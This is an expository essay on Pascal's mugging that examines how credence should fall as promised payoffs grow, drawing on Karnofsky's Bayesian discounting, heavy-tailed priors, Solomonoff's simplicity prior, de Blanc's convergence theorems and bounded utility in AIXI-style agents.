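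Pascal should lower his credence when he notices that the mugger uses this procedure, because a con man has an obvious reason to make the offer depend on how little Pascal trusts him, while someone with a fixed sum to give away has none. But he should lower it only once, and by the same factor whether the offer turns out to be 10¹⁸ days or 10²², because impostors and genuine magicians who follow the procedure will both name whichever number it yields. Pascal may have some other reason to think that fewer beings could deliver 10²² days, but that would affect π(*N*) and has nothing to do with the mugger's honesty.

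A mugger who speaks second also benefits from any mistake in Pascal's estimate, and this is the subject of Russell's dialogue. Pascal expects to meet more muggers tomorrow, so he decides today which offers to accept and resolves to stick to his plan. If he could trust himself to judge the evidence correctly, he should plan to accept every offer that looks favourable at the time, but Arnauld doubts that he can.

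In the simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Whatever he guesses, he should plan using the average of the two chances, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for a wallet worth one happy day and offers a payoff that looks like a 50 percent return based on Pascal's guess.

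If Pascal guesses that the chance of the mugger keeping his promise is 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the average chance, this is worth only about 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth more than 7,500 days, so he should accept. Pascal finds it bizarre that he should pay the mugger only if the man strikes him as especially untrustworthy. Arnauld explains that a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be an underestimate, and the mugger has raised his promise to match it.

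Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at the average. Arnauld grants this for the simple model. But real judgements of character carry some information, so Pascal should adjust his credence somewhat, and he may misjudge by how much.

Arnauld then proposes a model that measures errors in orders of magnitude, in which Pascal is as likely to overestimate a probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold. These errors still inflate expected payoffs on average. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value. Arnauld supposes that the true probabilities follow a normal distribution around 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and that Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. By Russell's figures, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor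 of 225, so he would refuse a mugger who offers what looks like a hundredfold return but not one who offers what looks like a thousandfold return. He should raise an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by a factor of about 1,500.

These figures do not follow from the stated assumptions, and the correct ones protect Pascal much less. After an estimate of 10⁻¹², the order of magnitude of the true probability has a normal distribution with a mean of about −14.8 and a variance of 36/13. The expected probability is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², far higher than the mean order of magnitude suggests, because a few relatively high values dominate the average. Pascal should therefore raise his estimate. He should cut only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹². He should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ about ninefold, where Russell gives a factor of about 5,000, and raise an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ about 900,000 times. Mistakenly using 13/36 as the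 variance reproduces Russell's factor of 225 for the estimate of 10⁻¹².

Russell's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. The discount for error is always finite, so a mugger who offers a high enough return will still get the wallet. Russell's model also leaves out the dependence that Baumann wanted, since a mugger's chance of being honest varies with his appearance but not with the size of his promise. In the simplest version, Pascal's considered credence is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whether the mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days or ten thousand times as many.

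## Discounting by what large claims have been worth before

In your experience, five dollars has bought lunches and perhaps helped a charity a little, but it has never done good on the scale the mugger promises. This is a reason to doubt his offer that doesn't depend on his honesty. If most actions have modest effects, an estimate that puts one of them far above the rest is probably mistaken.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this into a formal argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticises donors who multiply several rough guesses together and give to the charity with the highest product. He treats the product as a noisy measurement and combines it with a prior for how much good actions generally do.

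One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. A few excellent reviews barely move a beer's score from the average, because they could easily be luck.

### The adjustment

Let *X* be the claimed benefit, on a scale where an average action scores 0. Suppose your prior for the true benefit is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *s*², and the claim equals the true benefit plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance *e*². Bayes' rule then gives

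adjusted estimate = *X* × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

If *s* is 1, a claim of 10 is worth 8 when its error is 0.5, 5 when its error is 1, and about 0.1 when its error is 10.

Karnofsky assumes that the mugger's claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2*X*, so he sets *e* equal to *X*. With *s* = 1, the adjusted estimate is *X*/(1 + *X*²). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. If your credence in a payoff of *N* were exactly 1/*N*, promises of every size would be worth the same. Here credibility falls faster than that, so the larger promises are worth less.

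Karnofsky contrasts his formula with a discount that sounds cautious. Someone who thinks a claim of a million has a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless still values it at 100, while under his formula it is worth a millionth.

This is because a large claim hardly changes your beliefs. Hearing a claim of 1,000 makes a benefit of about 1,000 only 1.65 times as probable, which is less than one bit of evidence. The prior probability of a benefit that large was about 10⁻²¹⁷¹⁵¹, so it remains negligible. After hearing the mugger, you still expect almost exactly an average result.

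### How much the error must grow

The normal prior alone does not make larger claims worth less. If the error stays at 1 however much the mugger promises, every claim is worth half its face value, and he can still name a number large enough to get your money. Toby Ord, commenting on a later post by Karnofsky, doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested *X*/2 or the square root of *X* instead. The table shows the result of each assumption when *s* is 1.

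| Error | Claim of 10 | Claim of 1,000 | Claim of a million | As the claim grows further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 500,000 | rises without limit |
| √X | 0.91 | 0.999 | almost 1 | approaches 1 |
| X/2 | 0.38 | 0.004 | 0.000004 | falls to 0 |
| X | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | falls to 0 |

Karnofsky's later GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, defends the assumption that an estimate's error grows in proportion to the benefit claimed. He thinks any back-of-the-envelope estimate has about the same chance of being completely wrong, meaning that the true benefit is average or worse. That chance stays constant only if the error grows in this way.

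The post also considers several independent estimates that agree on *X* and are equally rough. With *K* of them, the combined error falls to *X*/√*K*, and the adjusted estimate can reach at most √*K*/2. That maximum is 0.5 for one estimate and 5 for a hundred. Taking a claim of 1,000 at half its face value would require a million independent estimates. This is why Karnofsky prefers checking a charity from many angles to refining one calculation.

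His assumption fits a mugger's promise better than a measurement. A mugger can say "a googolplex" as easily as "a million", so the number he names is little evidence of what he can deliver. But a health worker who counts ten times as many vaccinated children has usually seen more children, and her percentage error may even be smaller.

Large claims can also lose their value when their errors are independent of the true value, if very large errors are common enough. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* studies selection for a high measured value, where the measured value is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the chance of a large error falls off faster than an exponential, as it does for a normal error, the expected true value rises without limit as the measured value does. If large errors are much more common than that, and the ratio of their probability to that of equally large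 true values grows faster than the values themselves, the expected true value falls back to average.

This condition is close to the price test. It requires the odds that a large claim is true to fall faster than the claim grows. So if you treat promises as measurements, you still need to know how rare large benefits are compared with large mistakes.

### Large effects that really happened

A normal prior can also make you reject good evidence. Suppose a careful trial finds a benefit of 1,000 with a standard error of 10. With *s* = 1, the formula reduces this to 9.9, give or take about 1. That value is practically impossible according to both the prior and the trial, since it is almost ten standard deviations above the prior mean and 99 standard errors below the trial's result.

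Statisticians call such a case a conflict between the prior and the data. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) recommends heavy-tailed priors, which give extreme values more probability. If the prior probability of a benefit above *x* were 1/*x*², the adjusted estimate would be about 999.7. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) describes the same pattern for experiments that compare two versions of a product. A heavy-tailed prior shrinks results close to zero a great deal and very large ones much less.

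Carl Shulman raised the problem for charities in a comment on the second GiveWell post. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops, also did far more good than a typical charity. Under a normal prior with mean 0, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile is 128 standard deviations above average. Its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁵⁶⁹, so raising it to even odds would take nearly 12,000 bits of evidence. Shulman points out that a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more probable explanation of the evidence.

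Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved is unreasonable, but thought a lognormal prior was defensible. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution, so it varies by factors instead of fixed amounts. Ord thought even a lognormal prior gives too little probability to successes like smallpox vaccination.

In a reply to other critics, Karnofsky also denied that his prior rules out very high expected value. He wrote that a possible vast benefit does not disqualify an action, but is not enough to recommend it without a strong case that the action will work. His prior describes how good an action is relative to the alternatives, so it need not give any particular event an extremely low probability. Comparing a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives with an even chance of saving one exaggerates the first option's advantage if the calculation leaves out the further effects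 of helping one person, which may include a small chance of enormous ones.

That is a fair warning about comparing charities, but unlike the argument about error, it raises the value of the ordinary action without making the mugger's promise any less credible. To refuse him on these grounds, you would have to argue that the neglected effects of spending five dollars elsewhere are as valuable as what he offers.

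### Lognormal and power-law priors

Karnofsky says his conclusion does not depend on the normal distribution. He argues that if the chance that the true benefit is zero or less stays constant as the claim grows, the claim eventually has a negligible effect on most common priors. This holds for any prior with a finite expected payoff when the error is normal with a standard deviation equal to the claimed payoff, *X*. As *X* grows, the claim becomes almost equally probable for every true benefit that contributes much to the prior's expected payoff, so the adjusted estimate approaches that expected payoff.

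Under a lognormal prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the adjusted estimate settles at about 14 as the claim grows. Under a power-law prior with a tail of 1/*x*², starting at 1, it settles at 2. With a tail of 1/*x*, which is just heavy enough to make the prior's expected payoff infinite, the estimate keeps rising. It is about 9 for a claim of 1,000 and 16 for a claim of a million, and each further factor of ten adds about 2.3. With a tail of 1/√*x*, the estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the claim.

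Heavy tails matter much more if the error is a fixed number of orders of magnitude, which is a natural assumption for an estimate made by multiplying uncertain factors. Dickens (2016), in *On Priors*, tries several priors on a claimed benefit of 10⁴⁰ times the benefit of giving the same money directly to poor households. The claim has an error of two orders of magnitude, so a true value a hundred times higher or lower would be unsurprising.

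| Prior, with a median of 1 | Adjusted estimate of a claim of 10⁴⁰ | Effect of making the claim ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude | 225 | 1.15 times higher |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude | 10⁸ | 1.6 times higher |
| Power law, tail falling as 1/x^3 | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 10 times higher |
| Power law, tail falling as 1/x^2 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10 times higher |
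| Power law, tail falling as 1/x^1.1 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10 times higher |

The last column follows from the formulas behind the estimates. Dickens calls all of these expected values, but the lognormal figures are medians and the power-law figures are means. For the median of 225, the corresponding mean is about 420, which makes little difference to the comparison.

Under every prior in the table, a larger claim is worth more. With a lognormal prior, the adjusted median is *X* raised to the power σ²/(σ² + *s*²), where σ is the standard deviation of the prior and *s* now stands for the error, both in orders of magnitude. For the first row, that power is 1/17, so a claim of 10⁴⁰ shrinks to almost nothing, but a googolplex becomes a number with more than 10⁹⁸ digits. A power-law prior divides every very large claim by the same factor. As in Russell's model, a large enough offer overcomes the discount.

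These results treat a mugger's promise as very strong evidence. If the error is two orders of magnitude, a claim of 10⁴⁰ is about 10⁸⁷ times as probable when the true benefit is 10⁴⁰ as when it is 1. That is about 289 bits of evidence, far more than anyone's unsupported word deserves. Under a lognormal prior, the adjusted median eventually falls as claims grow only if the error grows faster than the square root of the number of orders of magnitude claimed. Karnofsky's assumption, applied to logarithms, easily meets this condition. It gives a claim of 10⁴⁰ an error of 40 orders of magnitude, which reduces the adjusted median to about 1.01.

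### What the data can tell us

To see what shape the prior might have, Dickens plots estimates from the Disease Control Priorities Project, which compared health programmes by their cost per disability-adjusted life year, roughly the cost of one extra year of healthy life. The estimates range from about $1 to about $10,000 and look somewhat like a sample from a lognormal distribution. Dickens warns that there are too few of them to establish the distribution's shape. They also cover only global health programmes that somebody thought worth evaluating, and the estimates themselves may be wrong.

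Ord, commenting on the first GiveWell post, also considers the lognormal distribution only a useful approximation for health programmes. It leaves out programmes that do harm, and it fails at the top of the range because some programmes save almost as much money as they cost, or more. Their benefit per dollar of net cost can be arbitrarily high, even though each helps a limited number of people.

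People dispute even how widely ordinary charities vary in cost-effectiveness. In another comment on that post, David Barry supposes that saving a life for 100 dollars would put a charity in the top 5 percent. If the middle 95 percent of charities span four orders of magnitude, the typical charity needs about 4,500 dollars to save a life. If they span only one, it needs about 260 dollars.

The mugger's offer is far outside this range. Suppose Pascal's wallet contains five dollars. Bostrom's 10¹⁸ happy days then come to about 5 × 10¹⁴ years per dollar, whereas the best programme in the data provides about one. The data span four orders of magnitude, and the prior would have to extend almost fifteen further to cover the offer. To reach a googolplex, it would have to extend about a googol orders of magnitude further.

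Two priors can fit the same data and still give vastly different probabilities for a payoff as large as Bostrom's. Suppose the median programme provides a healthy year for 100 dollars, and 2.5 percent of programmes are at least 100 times better. A lognormal distribution that fits both facts gives a benefit of Bostrom's size a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, while a power law that fits them gives about 10⁻¹¹. The power law also has an infinite expected payoff, because its tail falls only as 1/*x*^0.65. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, finds that inferences about treatments selected for their extreme results depend similarly on the choice of prior.

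One might choose between these shapes by asking how benefits come about. Dickens weakly prefers the lognormal because he reasons that if an action's effects multiply as they spread, the result should roughly follow that distribution. But he rejects the power law partly because it values the most speculative projects so highly, and he admits that choosing parameters for their results is somewhat circular. Using such a prior against the mugger would be circular too if the only reason for its thin tail was that it lets you refuse him. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) reports medians because its very heavy-tailed distributions have unrealistically high means. Medians may well describe the typical outcome better, but they leave out the rare outcomes that make the mugger's offer attractive.

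In a reply to Dickens, Shulman recommends dividing your credence among several distributions and letting the evidence change their weights. This avoids ruling out a heavy tail in advance, but the thin tail then gives much less protection. Suppose you give a one in a billion chance to the power law with a tail of 1/*x*² and the rest to the narrower lognormal distribution in the table. A claim of 10⁴⁰ with an error of two orders of magnitude is more than 10²⁰ times as probable under the power law. After hearing it, you would be almost certain the power law was right, and your adjusted estimate would be about 10²⁶ instead of a few hundred.

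## Setting the prior by simplicity

When past experience doesn't settle which prior to use, people often prefer simpler hypotheses. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned that preference into a formula for prediction, before anyone had thought of the mugging. If his formula makes credence fall fast enough as the promised payoff grows, it gives Pascal an independent reason for that fall, which his own functions lacked.

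### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can output it. The measure also applies to a hypothesis about the world, if you treat the hypothesis as a program that generates what you observe.

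The programs must be *self-delimiting*, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where each one ends. If you feed such a machine coin tosses, the chance that it reads a particular program of *L* bits is 2⁻ᴸ, and these chances sum to at most 1. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* defines Solomonoff's prior for a string of data as the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. A closely related version gives each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity. Under this simplicity prior, a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

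*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the prior as combining two old principles. It follows Epicurus, who wanted to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, by giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and Occam, who preferred simple explanations, by giving those more. The total error from predicting with this prior has an upper limit proportional to the complexity of the true hypothesis. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), no other reasonable prior does much better, where "reasonable" means roughly that a short program can approximate it.

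The *Treatise* also goes too far in calling the prior completely objective, because complexity depends on the programming language. A program that translates one language into another limits the difference in complexity to a constant, but a 1,000-bit translator can still change a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. The choice of language doesn't affect how credence behaves as promises grow without limit, but it could determine whether you accept a particular promise. *K* also can't be calculated in general, because no procedure always finds the shortest program that outputs a given string, though any program that outputs the string gives an upper limit on its complexity.

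### Short names for large numbers

At a price of 1, a credence of 2⁻ᴷ passes the price test only if *K* is at least log₂ *N*. The hypothesis that the mugger will save a googol lives therefore needs about 332 bits of complexity to pass, roughly as much as 42 characters of text. Only the bits beyond those in the ordinary explanation count, since both hypotheses must describe a world with streets and strangers.

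The stranger's claim could plausibly require 332 extra bits. Yudkowsky noted in 2007 that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" takes a much longer program to specify than the English phrase suggests. The program would have to specify an outer world that can run enormous computations and connect the stranger in front of you to somebody there. You could reasonably refuse a promise of a googol lives because the claim behind it is too complex.

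In the summary that opens *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger offers a googolplex lives instead. To offset that number, the program for the hypothesis would need to be about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits long. At one bit per atom, it would fill more than 10²⁰ copies of the visible universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the stranger made the promise in one sentence, and adding a googolplex to a program that already describes his powers takes very few bits.

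Up-arrow notation makes the mismatch worse. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

The tower 3↑↑4 is 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987 and has about 3.6 trillion digits. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

| Promised payoff | Complexity needed to refuse at a price of 1 | Characters needed to type the number |
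|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 bits | 5 |
| A googol, 10^100 | 332 bits | 6 |
| A googolplex, 10^10^100 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits | 9 |
| 3↑↑5 | A number of bits with 3.6 trillion digits | 4 |

Most large numbers do not have short programs. Of all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, fewer than one in a thousand have a program shorter than 90 bits. A typical number *N* has a complexity of at least about log₂ *N*, so its prior weight is about 1/*N* or a little less, which is the rate the price test requires. A simplicity prior would therefore protect you quite well from a mugger who picked his number at random.

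But the person making the promise picks a number he can name. If he has 1,000 characters to name it, the name takes up at most about 8,000 bits. The number's complexity can then lower your credence by a factor of no more than about 10²⁴⁰⁸, and he can easily name a payoff large enough to outweigh this.

Even that reduction mostly disappears once you have heard his promise. Any hypothesis that accounts for your evidence must generate the sentence he spoke, including the number, whether he is honest or lying. A program that has already generated the number needs only a few more bits to create that many lives. In the odds formula for promises, a longer shortest description of *N* lowers both π(*N*), the share of speakers who can deliver *N*, and *q*(*N*), the chance that an impostor names it. If impostors favor numbers with short descriptions about as strongly as the prior does, the two effects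 cancel, and the odds that he is honest stop falling as *N* grows.

The complexity of human values adds only a constant to *K*, however much the mugger promises. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post, objects that a hypothesis about 3↑↑↑↑3 units of harm should be far more complex than the number 3↑↑↑↑3. Harm is easy to talk about, but a program that produces it has to specify what harm is, and human values are complicated. That specification is long, but the program needs it only once. It can then run the same routine 3↑↑↑↑3 times, and the instruction to repeat it is only slightly longer than a description of the number.

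One could reply that identical copies of a life add no value, so the lives must all differ. But a short program can also list every possible life in turn. If only finitely many lives are worth counting, the list ends, but then value has an upper limit.

### Adding up the universes

A short argument from the LessWrong discussions shows that a simplicity prior does not make high-payoff cases rare enough to keep the expected payoff finite. The program "produce the first universe with utility above *n*²" goes through possible universes in a fixed order, calculates the utility of each, and stops at the first one that is good enough. Such a universe exists for every *n* if utility has no upper limit. Only the number *n* changes from one version of the program to another, and writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the program's prior weight is about a constant divided by *n*. Multiplied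 by a utility of at least *n*², this adds at least an amount proportional to *n* to the expected payoff. These contributions grow without limit as *n* increases, so their sum is not finite.

This is slightly wrong, because weights proportional to 1/*n* have an infinite sum and so can't form a prior. Log *n* bits are enough to write the number but don't tell the machine where it ends. To fix this, you can first write down how many binary digits *n* has, writing each digit of that count twice, and then add a marker and *n* itself. A million has 20 binary digits, and 20 is 10100 in binary, so the count takes 10 bits, the marker 2 and the number 20, for a total of 32.

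In general this takes about log *n* + 2 log log *n* bits, and the weight becomes proportional to 1/(*n* (log *n*)²). These weights do have a finite sum. But each program now contributes

*n*² × 1/(*n* (log *n*)²) = *n*/(log *n*)²

times the constant, and this still grows without limit. Leaving out the constant, it is about 10 when *n* is 1,000, about 2,500 when *n* is a million and about 1.1 million when *n* is a billion.

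The constant may be tiny, because the universes have to agree with everything you have seen so far. The program in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* ensures this by listing all your past observations before it produces anything new. That list could take an enormous number of bits, but its length does not depend on *n*. If the fixed part of the program took 1,000 bits, the program's contribution would pass 1 when *n* reached about 10³⁰⁷. With a longer fixed part, the contribution would still pass 1, but at a larger *n*.

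The simplicity prior also contains the heavy-tailed priors that make large promises hard to discount. For any distribution of payoffs that a program can calculate, Solomonoff's prior is at least 2⁻ᴷ times that distribution, up to a constant factor, where *K* is now the distribution's complexity. Suppose a distribution gives 3↑↑↑*k* lives a probability of 2⁻ᵏ and takes 500 bits to describe. Its share of the prior is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, but any share above zero makes your expected payoff infinite, as in the unlimited St Petersburg game.

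### De Blanc's proof

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that replacing 2⁻ᴷ with a prior that falls faster as complexity *K* grows is not enough, no matter how much faster it falls. Examples include squaring the exponent, or giving a hypothesis of complexity *K* a weight of 1 divided by 3↑↑↑*K*.

In de Blanc's model, actions and observations are both numbers, and an unknown function determines which observation follows each action. You have tried a finite set of actions and recorded the results. De Blanc makes three assumptions.

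- You give some credence to every computable function that assigns an observation to each action and agrees with your records. You may consider other hypotheses as well.
- If we number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, there is a computable function *b* with *b*(*n*) greater than zero, such that your credence in the hypothesis that program *n* computes is at least *b*(*n*). Your credences need not be computable themselves.
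- The utility of an observation is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function *V*.

Solomonoff's prior satisfies the second assumption even though the complexity *K* is not computable. The length of program *n* is an upper limit on the complexity of whatever it computes, so 2 to the power of minus that length is a lower limit on the weight the prior gives to that output. The same reasoning applies to any penalty that is a computable function of complexity, including 1/(3↑↑↑*K*).

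Let *k* be an action you haven't tried. Let *B*(*x*) be the largest number output by programs 0 to *x* on input *k*, ignoring those that never stop.

*B* resembles the Busy Beaver function, which *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) defines as the longest time that a Turing machine of a given size can take to halt when started on a blank tape. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer, and its size here is its number of internal states. The function grows faster than any computable function. Aaronson reports in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the five-state value is 47,176,870, and in 2022 Pavel Kropitz found that the six-state value exceeds 10↑↑15. The instructions for a six-state machine fit into 58 bits. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that another researcher raised the lower bound in June 2025 and raised it again nine days later.

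De Blanc first proves that *B* exceeds every computable function *f* infinitely often. If *B* exceeded some *f* only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to *f* would give a computable function *F* that was always greater than *B*. By a standard theorem of computer science, a program can use its own number, so some program, say number *m*, outputs *F*(*m*) whatever its input. But *B*(*m*) is the largest output of programs 0 to *m*, so it must be at least *F*(*m*), which contradicts *F* always being greater than *B*.

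You can turn any program *n* into a hypothesis about the world, *G*(*n*). For every action you have already tried, *G*(*n*) gives the result you recorded. For any other action, it runs program *n* on input *k* and, if the program outputs a number *M*, searches for the first observation whose *V* is at least *M* in size. The search always succeeds because *V* is unbounded. If program *n* stops, *G*(*n*) is a complete hypothesis that agrees with all your evidence, so you must give it some credence, and the utility it predicts for an untried action is at least *M* in size.

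A computer can carry out this construction without knowing whether program *n* will ever stop, because it only has to write the new program and never has to run it. So 1/*b*(*G*(*n*)) is also a computable function of *n*. It is an upper limit on how many times the payoff must exceed 1 before the hypothesis contributes 1 to your expected utility. Let *q*(*x*) be the largest value of this limit for programs 0 to *x*, rounded up. (This *q* has nothing to do with impostors.)

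Since *q* is computable, *B*(*x*) is at least *q*(*x*) for infinitely many values of *x*. For each of these, the hypothesis built from the program that produced *B*(*x*) has a utility of at least *B*(*x*) in size, and your credence in it is at least 1/*q*(*x*), so their product is at least 1 in size. *B* has no upper limit, so this gives infinitely many different hypotheses. An infinite sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards zero, and these do not. Your expected utility for action *k* therefore doesn't converge, and the same argument applies to any action you have not tried.

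Choosing a smaller *b* makes *q* grow faster, but *q* remains computable and *B* still overtakes it infinitely often. The proof would apply to any harsher penalty on complexity that Pascal chose, as long as he could program a positive lower limit on his credences.

This result doesn't by itself show that you can't choose between actions, because *G*(*n*) predicts the same observation for every untried action. If you compare two such actions one hypothesis at a time, as with the god who will play the St Petersburg game whatever you do, these hypotheses contribute nothing to the difference. But if the hypotheses are changed slightly, so that the vast payoff follows only if you choose *k* and every other untried action leads to one fixed, dull observation, the proof works for the difference between *k* and any rival. Equally simple hypotheses reward the rival instead, so if utility has no upper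 limit, infinitely many terms of at least 1 favour each action.

### Policies and perceptions

In the 2007 model, an agent's utility depends on the outcome of a single action. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly. At each step, the environment produces a perception that may depend on all the actions so far. The agent follows a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from the whole history, and its utility depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions.

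The assumptions about credence are nearly the same as before. If a program can certify sequences of perceptions with utilities above any limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. These results hold after any finite history, so gathering evidence first would not help. By Bayes' rule, an environment that was certain to produce what you have seen cannot lose credence. Infinitely many such environments still predict utilities larger than one divided by your credence in them.

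De Blanc calls the paper's focus on utility that depends only on perceptions perhaps its most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that a person cares about seeing their family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The assumption matters for the mugging because you would never see the people the mugger offers to save. If utility depends on something other than perceptions, the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the expectation converges depends on the utility function.

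I doubt that muggers' victims can take much comfort from this.

The argument about the first universe with utility above *n*² assumes that utility includes everything of value in a universe, whether or not anyone perceives it. The argument requires only a family of universes whose utilities provably grow without limit, such as those generated by a program that creates a happy life *N* times, for ever larger *N*.

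### The ways out that de Blanc lists

His simplest suggestion is a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence under any prior. Ord notes that many decision theorists have gone further and concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational. A bound changes the promise's value but not its credibility, so it doesn't answer Pascal's question. The bound would also have to be low to protect Pascal. If his credence in the promise is 10⁻¹⁶ and his wallet is worth one happy day, he is safe only if no reward can be worth more than 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 340 billion lives of eighty years.

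Recent work on universal agents bounds utility implicitly. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gives every environment in a very broad computable class a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and maximises its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let it pursue other goals, provided that its utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines the utility of the whole as precisely as you like. They also assume that only finitely many actions and perceptions are possible at each step, which ensures that every continuous utility function is bounded and that an optimal policy exists.

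The standard version of AIXI meets this condition by discounting the future. For example, if a happy day at step *t* counts for 2⁻ᵗ, an endless run of happy days is worth 1 in total, and all the days after the tenth make up less than a thousandth of that. A mugger could therefore promise such an agent very little of value.

Bounding the utility does not guarantee that there is a best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the step at which it first takes a certain action. It should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. They also consider hypotheses that stop making predictions at some point. One can treat the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. For the second reading, they study a rule that assumes the worst continuation. This rule still needs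 a bound, because the expectation of an unbounded utility can be infinite.

De Blanc next suggests a utility function that no program can calculate. His example values a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity, which has no upper limit, but he writes that every policy then has a finite expected utility. That is correct for the sample prior in his paper, which gives program number *n* a weight of 2⁻ⁿ before rescaling. A 20-bit program has a number of around a million, so its weight is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, whereas Solomonoff's prior would give it about 2⁻²⁰.

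The example fails under Solomonoff's prior. An environment that spells out the number *n* has a weight of at least 1/(*n* (log *n*)²), up to a constant factor. For most *n*, the resulting sequence has a complexity of about log *n*, so the environment contributes at least about 1/(*n* log *n*). The sum of these terms grows without bound, though extremely slowly.

A utility function that rises more slowly can be unbounded and still have a finite expectation under the simplicity prior. One example values *N* lives at the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *N* or any larger number. But because a six-state Turing machine can run for more than 10↑↑15 steps, 10↑↑15 lives would be worth at most 58 units plus a constant. Anyone who thinks each additional life matters as much as the last will find this almost as objectionable as a bounded utility function.

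The remaining suggestion is to consider fewer hypotheses. Around 2011, a LessWrong poster believed de Blanc's assumptions already allowed this and offered a counterexample. The poster took a list of hypotheses, gave the *i*th a credence of 3/4ⁱ, and kept its payoff below 2ⁱ. The expected payoff is then less than 3, even though the payoffs on the list have no upper limit.

The arithmetic is right, but the list of hypotheses is too short. De Blanc requires some credence in *every* computable function that agrees with the evidence. Someone replied with a function that matched the fourth hypothesis on every action tried so far but did something quite different elsewhere. No evidence yet distinguishes the two, so a prior that includes one must include the other. The poster accepted this.

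The counterexample would work if you could give zero credence to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has ruled them out, such as that the laws of physics hold on every day except one. Many people would happily do this. But a credence of zero can never rise, and you would need to exclude more than a few silly cases. In every remaining set of hypotheses, the payoffs would have to grow slowly enough relative to the credences, which is the condition Pascal was trying to justify.

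### Penalties that escape the theorem

Another participant in the same discussion proposed dividing by the payoff directly. The hypotheses are numbered, and the *n*th gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ divided by its payoff (counting any payoff below 1 as 1). The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the *n*th hypothesis contributes at most 2⁻ⁿ to the expected payoff, so the sum converges even though no hypothesis has a credence of zero, which seems to be exactly what de Blanc proved impossible.

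This is possible because the theorem's second assumption fails under the new prior. It requires a function *b* that returns a positive number for every program, including those that never stop. Under the new prior, a positive lower limit on the credence of *G*(*n*) would give an upper limit on its payoff, and so on the output of program *n*, even if you didn't know whether the program stops. If you could calculate such a limit for every program, you could also calculate a function that *B* never exceeds. De Blanc's lemma rules this out, so no suitable *b* exists and the theorem does not apply.

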